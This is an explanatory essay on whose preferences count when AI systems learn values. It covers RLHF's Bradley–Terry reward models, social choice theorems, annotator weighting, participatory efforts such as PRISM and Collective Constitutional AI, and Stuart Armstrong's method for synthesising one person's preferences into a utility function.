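# Which human preferences count when AI systems learn values

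## What value learning is and where preferences get combined

Value learning is the attempt to use what people choose, state or do to infer what an AI system should aim for. Developers use it because nobody can write a rule in advance that separates good answers from bad ones for everything a user might ask. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people can recognise an acceptable answer far more easily than they can define one. So developers collect people's judgements of concrete examples and fit an objective to them.

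People judge answers differently. One reader wants a blunt answer and another a gentle one, and a single reader may want both candour and comfort. A system with one objective cannot satisfy all of these preferences, so every method of value learning gives some more weight than others, whether or not its designers intended it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026) describes it as one part of post-training, which turns a model that merely continues text into a usable assistant. Developers also train models on example answers and on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Human comparisons of answers matter most for qualities that can't be checked this way, such as tone and style.

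Learning from human preferences is older than chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better one, and the researchers fitted a reward function to many of these choices. The person could also call the clips equally good or incomparable. The researchers kept the ties but excluded incomparable pairs from the data.

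*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, an existing general-purpose language model, to create InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers per prompt, using prompts from a set of about 33,000. Each ranking was split into pairs, so nine ranked answers yielded 36 comparisons. The team then used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. In the last stage, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers without human judges, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

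The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. A fuller version multiplies the difference by a factor $\eta$, the choice sharpness, which measures how reliably a person picks the option they prefer. The standard version sets $\eta$ to 1 for everyone.

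The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score changes no probability. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. The same property let the InstructGPT team shift the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The formula also cannot represent lasting disagreement. Suppose annotators choose one answer over another 70% of the time. Each annotator might waver, or 70% might firmly want the first answer and 30% the second. A model fitted to that pair alone gives the same gap in score either way. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement was error and how much was a real difference in what they wanted.

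Training the language model then means choosing a policy $\pi$, the rule that gives each possible answer its probability, so as to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the distribution of training prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so the first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The starting policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero when nothing has changed. The positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for moving. Halpern and colleagues write this weight as $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ in their notation means a weaker penalty. Without the penalty, the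 policy could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates.

If training works perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 0.3 points higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 20. A small error in how the scores combine people's preferences can therefore change behaviour a lot.

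### Order, strength and the problem of a common scale

A preference is ordinal if it only ranks the options and cardinal if it also gives the size of the gap between them. Utility is a number for how highly a person values an option, and intensity is the difference in utility between two options. Clicking on the better of two answers expresses an ordinal preference. Some teams ask for more detail, but Lambert describes early work in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale and, before training, the developers reduced each rating to which answer was preferred.

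Economists have a standard method, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for obtaining one person's cardinal utilities from choices among gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B lies halfway between A and C on that person's utility scale. If the person's choices are consistent in a few specified ways, such comparisons determine the whole scale except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature.

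Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices, but it makes their contribution to a group total ten times as large. Adding up different people's utilities therefore requires a common unit, which their choices among gambles do not provide. This is the problem of interpersonal comparison. It is most severe for what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) imagines one person who believes heavy pollution is categorically wrong and another who believes the same about restricting how anyone drives. A system that measured the strength of both values could find that they are infinite and opposed. Capping them would make it possible to add them, but would misrepresent what both people believe.

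In a hypothetical case, an AI system can adopt behaviour A or behaviour B. Of 100 people, 90 prefer A to B by 0.1 units of utility each, and 10 prefer B to A by 2 units each. If everyone votes for the behaviour they prefer, A wins by 90 to 10. The utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's utility and counts each person equally, is higher for B, because the ten would gain 20 units in total from B, while the ninety would gain 9 in total from A.

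The result depends heavily on the assumption that utilities are comparable, meaning that one unit stands for the same thing in all 100 people. B wins the sum only if the ten care by more than 0.9 units each on the common scale. If their reported 2 corresponds to 0.8 on everyone else's scale, B's total falls to 8 and A wins under both rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar idea in a 2004 proposal for a superintelligent system guided by humanity's idealised wishes. He suggested that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a slight, muddled one held by 60%. Baum observes that following this suggestion means measuring the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, and then comparing that strength between people.

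### Two theorems about combining people's preferences

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, proves that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining individual rankings into one consistent group ranking can satisfy all of four conditions. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls such a rule a social welfare function. The first condition is that the rule must work whatever rankings people hold. The second is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must put it higher. The third is that the group's order of two options may depend only on how individuals order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The fourth is that no one person's preferences may always prevail.

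Condorcet's paradox, an older puzzle, illustrates why. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, not rules that also use how strongly people hold their preferences, on a scale comparable between people. It also doesn't apply to the case of the 100 people, which has only two options. Majority rule meets all four conditions there but still ignores how much the ten care. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, caution against reading the theorem as proof that direct public input is unworkable, because which conditions matter depends on the decision. Rules in actual use violate one of the conditions. The Borda count, which is closely related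 to standard reward models, violates independence.

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem assumes that each individual's preferences over gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that the preferences guiding the group's choices do too. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Harsanyi concluded that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. A rule based only on the worst-off person's utility, for example, violates at least one of these assumptions.

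Harsanyi's theorem says the rule must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights require a common unit for comparing people's utilities and the moral premise that everyone counts the same. Utilities derived from gambles also reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as the strength of their desires, so a cautious person and a bold one who would enjoy a prize equally can be assigned different utilities for it. Someone who denies that a person's choices between gambles show how much they care about the outcomes can therefore accept Harsanyi's mathematics and still deny that the sum measures the good of the group. The utilitarian standard is still common in alignment research. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, appeal to Harsanyi when they treat the population's average utility as what a reward model should recover.

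### Combining within one person and between people

Both theorems take each person's preferences as given, but a person's considerations often conflict and must be combined before that person has a ranking to contribute. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate this task from that of combining different people's rankings. They give an example in which the outcome depends on how the considerations are combined, even for one person. A moderation system must decide whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child. Removing it protects the child's dignity, while keeping it preserves a historical document and access to material in the public domain. A simple count of these considerations favours keeping it by two to one. If each option is instead judged only by the weightiest consideration, with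 the loss of history decisive against removal and the child's exposure decisive against keeping, the two options tie.

In RLHF, annotators weigh competing criteria privately and report only which answer they prefer. Developers influence that weighing through their instructions. The InstructGPT team asked annotators to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same person could reasonably prefer different answers at the two stages.

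Different people's preferences are combined afterwards, when the reward model is fitted. This is not much like an election, where voters usually choose from a short, fixed list of candidates. Dai and Fleisig stress that each annotator sees only a small sample from an unlimited range of answers. The reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged, so fitting it both settles disagreements between annotators and extends the result to new answers.

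### The three decisions

Seth Baum argues that deriving an AI system's ethics from a group's views involves three decisions, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

Standing determines whose values are included. An autonomous car that learns from its occupants' habits gives standing only to them, even though the pollution from fast driving affects other people too. With InstructGPT, standing went mostly to the annotators and OpenAI's researchers, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Customers submitted many of the prompts but did not choose between the answers used for training.

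Measurement means finding out what those people value, and different procedures can give very different results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses against present ones. The rates ranged from minus 6%, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. Much of the spread seemed to come from how researchers had asked. Baum also gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned her values from her driving would speed, while one that learned them from a questionnaire would save fuel.

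Aggregation is the rule that turns many views into one. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, so people who wrote more had more influence, and a persistent minority taught it obscenities that many others did not want. Counting each person once might have produced a different chatbot from the same public. In standard RLHF, fitting the Bradley–Terry model aggregates preferences, though developers usually present it as statistical estimation.

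Baum thinks that even a sufficiently capable system could not make these three decisions itself, because it would need some procedure for consulting people, and that procedure would already include an answer to all three. He compares this to the extension of the vote to women, which in several countries depended on a vote among men. He grants that consulting people can reduce how far designers impose their own views, and he notes that the aggregation rule makes no difference where measurement finds that everyone agrees. Standing, or whose preferences count, still matters in that case, because the people left out may not agree with the people who were asked.

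## Whose preferences are collected

Developers who fit a reward model usually count every comparison once, so someone who judges thirty pairs of answers has six times the influence of someone who judges five. Developers also decide whom to recruit, which prompts to show them and what to tell them to look for. These choices give some preferences more weight than others before developers apply any formula to combine them.

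### How collection sets weights

Suppose a developer recruits 100 annotators and obtains 1,000 labels, where a label is one choice between two answers. Twenty annotators work on the task full time and supply 600 labels, or 30 each. The other eighty work occasionally and supply 400, or 5 each. One group therefore makes up 20% of the people and gives 60% of the labels. A person's weight is their number of labels divided by the average number per person:

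$$w_i = \frac{n_i}{N/P}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of labels from person $i$, $N$ is the total number of labels and $P$ is the number of people. The average is 10 labels per person, so each full-time annotator has a weight of 3 and each occasional annotator a weight of 0.5. If everyone had equal influence, every weight would be 1.

Suppose that every label is a choice between a brief answer and a detailed one, and that the full-time annotators always choose the brief answer while the others always choose the detailed one. Brief answers win 60% of the comparisons, although 80% of the people prefer detailed ones. The Bradley–Terry model puts the brief answer ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. Counting each person equally would put the detailed answer ahead by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, perfect training multiplies the odds of a brief answer by about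 58 in the first case and divides them by about a million in the second.

The developer can correct this imbalance by weighting each full-time annotator's labels by one third and each occasional annotator's labels by two, which restores the split of 20 to 80. This requires a record of who gave each label. Weighting cannot recover the views of people who gave no labels, and if three annotators represent a large group, a large weight amplifies their personal quirks along with any views they share with the group. Equal weights among annotators may also be the wrong target, since the annotators may differ from the people the system will serve.

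The choice of prompts also affects how much each preference counts. Training maximises the average score over the training prompts, so a subject that makes up one prompt in a thousand has a thousandth of the weight in that average. A wheelchair user may care a lot whether travel advice mentions step-free access, but no annotator can express that preference if none of the prompts are about travel.

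Instructions to annotators control the result less than they appear to. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for annotators' latitude in judging which behaviour is better under the stated goals. In one of its examples, the principles include reducing a patient's anxiety, and annotators who rank the principles differently prefer different answers. The paper measures this discretion in two public collections of comparisons, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, and argues that current methods leave too much of it unexamined. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, likewise cites findings that a substantial portion of labels concerns cases where the principles conflict or favour neither answer.

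The size of that portion depends on the principles a researcher checks the labels against, because a longer list creates more conflicts and a shorter one leaves more cases undecided. But whenever the principles conflict or leave a case undecided, annotators rely on their own priorities. A developer who gave the same instructions to different people could therefore end up with a different reward model.

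### People outside the annotation pool

Annotators are a much smaller group than users. Users influence a system by submitting prompts, rating answers or returning to a product they like, and heavy users leave more of these signals than light users. The wider public includes people who never use the system. People affected by the system may belong to any of these groups or to none that the developer has considered. They include a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds to a model, and a former partner whom a user asks an assistant to track down.

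The interests of users can conflict with those of other people affected by an AI system. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, give the example of people who use an assistant to outcompete those without one for jobs or public services. Every user might approve of how the assistant behaves, so a survey of users would miss the harm to everyone else. Gabriel and Keeling expect developers to neglect non-users most easily when the harm to each is small but many are harmed. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish between the direct goals of a system's operator and the social goals of the society around it. A system can serve its operator's goals well while serving society's badly.

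Recruiting more annotators does not by itself solve this problem. An annotator who must pick the answer more helpful to the user judges from the user's side, even if the same system also screens that annotator's job applications. Gabriel and Keeling note that annotators' preferences may shape how a model treats people quite unlike them, especially when a company deploys one model across many countries.

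Some people affected by a system influence its training data without having any say over it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, discusses predictive policing, in which a model uses past arrests to forecast where crime will happen. Arrest records reflect where the police have looked as well as where crimes occurred. The most heavily policed communities therefore supply much of the data but have the least opportunity to correct the model. LaCroix treats alignment as a question of who a system is aligned for and what is sacrificed to align it, and argues that affected communities need institutions where they can contest its design.

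### The case for giving affected people standing

Developers cannot tell from records of what people do whose conduct a system should copy, or whether it should learn from cruel and reckless people too. If a developer instead trained the system on a moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree with the theory, even if it were correct, and the developer would have no proof that could convince them. Applying it to them anyway, through a powerful system, would impose one group's values on everyone else.

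Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, concludes that the better question is how to choose principles fairly among people who disagree. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) criticises two common targets for alignment: doing what people intend, and being helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that both leave gaps when a system deals with several parties at once. More importantly for whose preferences count, neither gives enough weight to the need to justify the system's operation to those it affects. The paper proposes that systems should follow principles chosen through a fair process, because developers can defend such principles to people with different beliefs.

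Several processes could be fair. One is to look for rules that people already endorse for different reasons. For example, a religious person and a secular one may both support a human right to bodily safety without agreeing on why people have it. Another is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a user would have reason to reject an assistant that helps users however much it harms others. A third is actual voting and public discussion. The first two identify rules that people could accept, and voting adds authority because people took part in the choice.

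Under this approach, affected people can count even if they provide no labels. Suppose a million users would enjoy an assistant that identifies strangers in the street from photographs. Adding up preferences would require weighing the users' enjoyment against the strangers' discomfort. Gabriel and Keeling doubt that such conflicts should always be settled by weighing preferences, because people have rights, including a right to some privacy, that do not depend on how many others would like to override them. A principle protecting privacy would rule the feature out without anyone having to survey the strangers.

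Gabriel and Keeling treat alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. In their account, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense, the developer at the user's, or society at the user's, for example by restricting users' freedom too much in the name of national security. Much of the argument depends on what counts as disproportionate, which Gabriel and Keeling leave to principles that a society has deliberated on and endorsed. Few societies have yet done so for AI, so for now the account is clearer about whose interests to weigh than about how to weigh them.

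Owing people a justification is also different from owing them a consultation. A developer could try to imagine affected people's objections, and some researchers propose that the model itself should anticipate them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) contrasts this approach with Jürgen Habermas's view that justification requires actual discussion with the people affected. The two can be combined, but the paper also cites evidence that simulations by language models still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. While this remains true, the practical case for asking people is strong, because a developer who guesses at their objections will miss some. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and recommends that all relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on the standards for each social role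 an AI system fills.

### Objections and replies

A critic can reply that the group of affected people has no clear boundary. A widely used assistant changes how employers hire, how students write and what people read online, so it affects almost everyone to some degree. No developer can consult all of them, and if only some have a right to be consulted, the developer must still choose whose preferences count.

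One answer is that standing can come in degrees. A developer can consult the people a system affects most and rely on general protections, such as rights, for the rest. Another answer, suggested by LaCroix's emphasis on contesting decisions, is to let people complain and obtain changes after a system's release. Those affected then identify themselves, so nobody needs a complete list in advance. This works poorly for people who don't know that a model was involved in a decision about them, or who have no time to complain. The boundary is vague, but that does not justify drawing it around the users, because many other people, such as the residents in the policing example, are clearly inside it.

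Some of those affected can't be surveyed at all. Gabriel and Keeling's use of "society" may include future generations, animals and the environment, but they leave studying those claims to later work. Learning from living people protects future people only as far as the living care about them, and people tend to care less about the more distant future. A larger sample won't change this. If future people or animals have standing, it must come from a principle that they count, which someone applies on their behalf. Gabriel and Keeling suggest that accounts of alignment that look beyond human interests may be better able to provide such a principle for animals.

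Another objection is that people have unequal stakes. Giving an equal vote to someone who finds a medical assistant's tone irritating and someone whose treatment depends on its advice seems unfair to the second person. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* addresses this difficulty for Gabriel's 2020 proposal that alignment is about fair procedures. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The paper proposes introducing randomness into algorithmic decisions. In a weighted lottery, for instance, a claim three times as strong as another gets three times the chance of success, and the weaker claim still has some chance.

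Proportional treatment requires somebody to measure the strength of people's claims, which differs from the intensity of their preferences. A patient may have a strong claim to a treatment that she barely wants. Gabriel has also argued that where norms of equal justice apply to an AI system, they call for particular attention to its effects on the worst-off members of society. These points count against giving every affected person the same weight, but they give no reason to assign anyone zero weight.

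Developers may object that the choice is legitimately theirs, just as a newspaper can set its house style without polling the public. They build the system, pay for it and bear legal responsibility for it, and customers who dislike it can go elsewhere. Majority opinion is also not always a good guide, since a public vote could approve of treating an unpopular group badly. Gabriel and Keeling accept part of this argument. They think an assistant may be partial to its user, within limits that protect others, but they do not treat a developer's loss of profit as a failure of alignment. For example, an assistant with strong privacy protections might be aligned and still fail as a business.

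The developer has more discretion when the people affected can switch to another system. A user who dislikes a chatbot's manner can do so, though *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that users come to rely on an assistant over time, while the developer may revise every feature they relate to. The paper treats such relationships as grounds for duties to individual users, like those of a trustee towards a beneficiary. But a job applicant whose CV a model rejects cannot switch to another model, and a duty owed to the employer who uses the model does not protect him. Discretion is therefore easiest to defend for matters such as tone and hardest for how a system treats third parties.

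### Attempts to ask more people

Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to record whose preferences a collection of feedback contains. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through an online platform for paid research, including samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, rating competing answers from 1 to 100. The researchers asked each person for six conversations (two on any subject, two about values and two about controversial issues), which prevented a few prolific participants from dominating the dataset.

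PRISM left disagreements unresolved and linked each rating to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it, so that later users of the data could choose their own weights and see what difference they made. Participants chose their own prompts, and the subjects they raised varied by group. Older people, for example, talked about elections more than younger people did. A developer who draws prompts from one group therefore collects data that reflects that group's concerns as well as its tastes. PRISM was a dataset, not a retrained model, and its participants had to be online and fluent in English, which excluded many people affected by AI.

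An earlier experiment did change a model. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge answers during training. Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI system should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote.

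The organisers favoured statements that had support in every opinion group. Their measure multiplies the groups' rates of agreement together, with a small adjustment for groups that have cast few votes. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and another has 20%. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller support a statement, it has 84% support overall but scores only 0.38. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49 and ranks higher. This rule gives a small group more influence than a simple count would, if its members vote alike. It also tends to exclude statements that divide the groups. Statements that put the common good before individual liberty failed, as did statements that put liberty first, so the finished constitution does not rank the two.

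The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two documents overlapped by about half, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human judges found them similarly helpful and harmless. Staff still influenced the outcome by writing the first statements, removing some that participants submitted, and rewording the winning ones so that a model could use them. In 2024 Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from this project and added it to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The much longer constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 was mainly the work of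 its own staff.

In 2023, OpenAI funded ten outside experiments in public decision-making about AI, and in August 2025 it reported its own exercise in *Collective Alignment*. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked answers to prompts on contested subjects and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, and found that they largely agreed. Where they differed, staff drafted possible changes to the document, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others. Participants therefore influenced the rules that guide training, but OpenAI decided which changes to make.

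*Going Public* (Groves and colleagues, 2023) had already pointed to this limit, based on interviews with industry practitioners. The practitioners saw public participation as worthwhile but expensive, and the paper found that companies' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power over decisions. The later exercises had more effect on documents and models, but their organisers still selected participants mainly by nationality, demographic traits or availability online. None selected people by how much an AI system affects their lives, which the argument for standing would require.

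## Combining one person's conflicting preferences

After a developer chooses whom to ask, each person's own preferences still conflict. Someone may want dessert tonight but also want to eat less sugar and wish they thought about food less. Annotators settle such conflicts privately before choosing an answer. A system that acts for someone over a long period needs its own way of settling them, including in situations the person has never considered.

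The most explicit proposal is the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9" (2019), which describes how an AI system could build a single utility function from one person's preferences at one moment. The system finds separate preferences in the person's thinking, gives each a weight, groups similar ones, puts them on a common scale and adds them. The person's preferences about their own preferences then raise or lower the weights. Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects other kinds of goals to be less stable in a system that can modify itself. He doesn't claim that people already have one.

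The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents the approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior. The system does most of the inferring, but people have to supply the right assumptions.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the weights

Armstrong and his co-author Mindermann argued in 2018 that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to establish what a person prefers. Behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how they turn wants into actions. If $R$ is a reward function that represents the wants and $p$ is a planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions, then the person's behaviour is

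$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer sees only the behavior $\pi$. A perverse planner $\bar p$ would do with any reward function what $p$ does with its opposite, so $\bar p(R) = p(-R)$ and therefore $\bar p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. This means that a person who wants the opposite of $R$ and always acts against their own wishes behaves exactly like a person who wants $R$ and pursues it sensibly. Both explanations predict the same action in every situation, so further observation can't show which is correct.

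Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation, doesn't help much either, because the perverse explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than the sensible one. People reject it at once because they already assume that others mostly try to get what they want, and that assumption doesn't come from the behaviour.

The same problem affects strength of preference. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a person bidding for milk and dark chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have a reason to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. Suppose she bids 3 for milk and 1 for dark. She may prefer milk by 2, or she may prefer it by only 1 and have an unwanted impulse to overbid by 1 for anything sweet. Someone who knew her preferences and biases could calculate her bids, but nobody could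 tell from the bids alone which explanation is right.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that researchers could instead assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention, an idea called resource rationality. Many apparent mistakes then become predictable, and a choice made after long thought counts as better evidence of someone's preferences than a hurried one. The theory has an advantage over a bare list of biases because psychologists can test whether people make the mistakes it predicts. But treating slow choices as better evidence is itself a weighting rule, and someone who trusts their first reactions could reject it.

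Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models, meaning the way they picture a situation when they judge it. Two people who behave identically can have different mental models, so the result about behaviour doesn't apply to this approach. He calls the choice a normative assumption, because nothing in nature requires anyone to treat these features of a person's thinking as their preferences. His *Ultra-simplified research agenda* notes that people model one another's minds instinctively but can't easily explain how, so developers would have to build the skill into an AI system deliberately.

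### From thoughts to weighted preferences

Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich or being poor, or doing something embarrassing with or without witnesses. Its weight is its intensity relative to the person's other partial preferences.

At any moment a person has only a few such comparisons in mind, so the system has to fill in the rest with hypothetical questions. Because questions can create new preferences, Armstrong allows only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that don't put people in an unusual state of mind or lead them through a long argument. The system also has to work out what people's concepts refer to. A preference for "natural" products makes little sense in a very different world, but people who use the word usually also think of such products as healthy, traditional and non-polluting,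 and those ideas still apply there.

He then builds in several adjustments to the weights:

- Preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations get less weight. People can say how they would treat conscious plants, but a conscious plant may not be a plant in the sense they understand. The discount applies even to someone who feels certain. Armstrong also suggests a slight penalty for ambiguous extreme situations, so that the system tends to avoid them.
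- Preferences that rest on a wrong prediction lose weight. People often imagine that achieving a goal will satisfy them for years, when the feeling soon fades.
- Preferences that rest on a false belief become conditional or disappear. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the system keeps the wishes for happiness and respect. If the expectation is wrong, it steers them away from the relationship.
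- Conditional preferences, such as wanting a different meal from yesterday's, count only if a small amount of new information can satisfy the condition. They count more when they fit a consistent picture of who the person is or wants to be.

Armstrong gives reasons for each of these adjustments, but he has no data to set their size, and some people lose more from them than others. The discount for extreme situations reduces the weight of a believer's strongest preferences if they concern heaven and hell, but it barely affects someone who cares mainly about daily comforts. Even after these adjustments, a selfish or bigoted person gets a selfish or bigoted utility function, although Armstrong has suggested removing anti-altruistic preferences before combining different people's functions.

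### Putting the preferences on one scale

The system next groups similar partial preferences and generalises them. For example, a fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become an aversion to violence and theft anywhere. Some of the resulting preferences contradict each other, but this doesn't worry Armstrong much because a compromise usually exists. An altruist with violent urges could do charity work and play aggressive online games. He expects such compromises to emerge when the system adds up the weighted preferences.

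Before adding a person's conflicting preferences, the system must normalise them, or convert them to a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine which preference prevails. *Toy model piece #2* compares a preference for one particular world over all others with an aversion to one particular world. It sets each preference's average score to zero and its highest score to one. With 100 possible worlds, the preference gives the favourite world a score of 1 and each of the others −1/99. The aversion gives the dreaded world a score of −99 and each of the others 1. If the favourite world is also the dreaded one, it totals −98 and every other world totals about 0.99, so the aversion far outweighs the preference.

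Armstrong considers this acceptable because satisfying the aversion rules out one world, while satisfying the longing rules out ninety-nine. But if a developer instead scaled each preference from 0 to 1, every world would total 1 and the result would be a tie, even though the person's wishes were the same.

Armstrong later found a fault in the addition itself, which is that an outcome can gain simply because the person has compared it with many poor alternatives. *Toy model piece #5 combining partial preferences* considers five outcomes and five preferences of equal weight: A over C, A over B, B over C, B over D and B over E. In the method he had been using, each preference adds half a point to the better outcome and takes half a point from the worse one. A is the better outcome in two preferences, so it totals 1. B loses half a point to A but gains one and a half against C, D and E, so it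 also totals 1. The method therefore ties A with B, even though the person prefers A to B. If the person also preferred B to some sixth outcome, B would overtake A.

The old method also exaggerated the strength of preferences. Preferences for A over B and for B over C put A one point ahead of C. Adding a direct preference for A over C doubled the gap to two points, although the first two preferences already implied that preference.

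Armstrong's replacement treats each preference as a target for the gap between two utilities. Suppose preference $i$ ranks outcome $H_i$ above outcome $G_i$ with weight $w_i$. When each preference compares just one pair, the system chooses the utility function $U$ that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\Big(w_i - \big(U(H_i) - U(G_i)\big)\Big)^2$$

He calls this quantity energy. In the example, setting B to zero gives A a utility of 2/3, C −2/3, and D and E −1 each. A is now above B, and the gap between A and C is 4/3. That lies between the gap of 1 from the direct comparison and the gap of 2 from adding the two smaller steps.

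The weight appears twice in the formula because Armstrong uses it both for how much better one outcome is and for how much it matters to get the comparison right. For a single pair of outcomes, the resulting gap is a weighted average of the targets. A preference of weight 2 in one direction and a preference of weight 1 in the other give a gap of 1. If someone expresses the same preference twice, with weights of 1 and 0.1, the gap is about 0.92, less than the 1 that the stronger statement alone would give. Armstrong wants this effect, since a weak statement is evidence that the preference isn't very strong.

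He thinks that how much better an outcome is and how much the comparison matters usually go together in people, though they might not in other agents. They can also diverge in people. A competition judge may think one entry is only slightly better than another and still feel strongly that it should win, and a single weight can't represent both the small difference and the strong feeling.

### The sorting robot

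Armstrong applies the whole procedure to an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The robot sorts blue eggs (bleggs) and red cubes (rubes) that arrive on a conveyor belt. Its preferences about where each object should end up are muddled, and they are weaker for bleggs than for rubes. Its answers also vary with the wording of the question, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation that measures this variation.

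The weights in the table are round numbers chosen for illustration, not Armstrong's own, but the preferences follow his.

| Preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bin over wrong bin | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Correct bin over floor | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each belt position over the next one to the right | 0.1 | 0.1 |

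The robot also slightly prefers some floor positions to others, with a weight of 0.001. Armstrong expects machine learning to treat the positions as practically equivalent and ignore these differences, although a tiny weight might not always mean that a preference is safe to drop. He admits that he put the unimportant differences into the example himself and is assuming that an algorithm would label them correctly.

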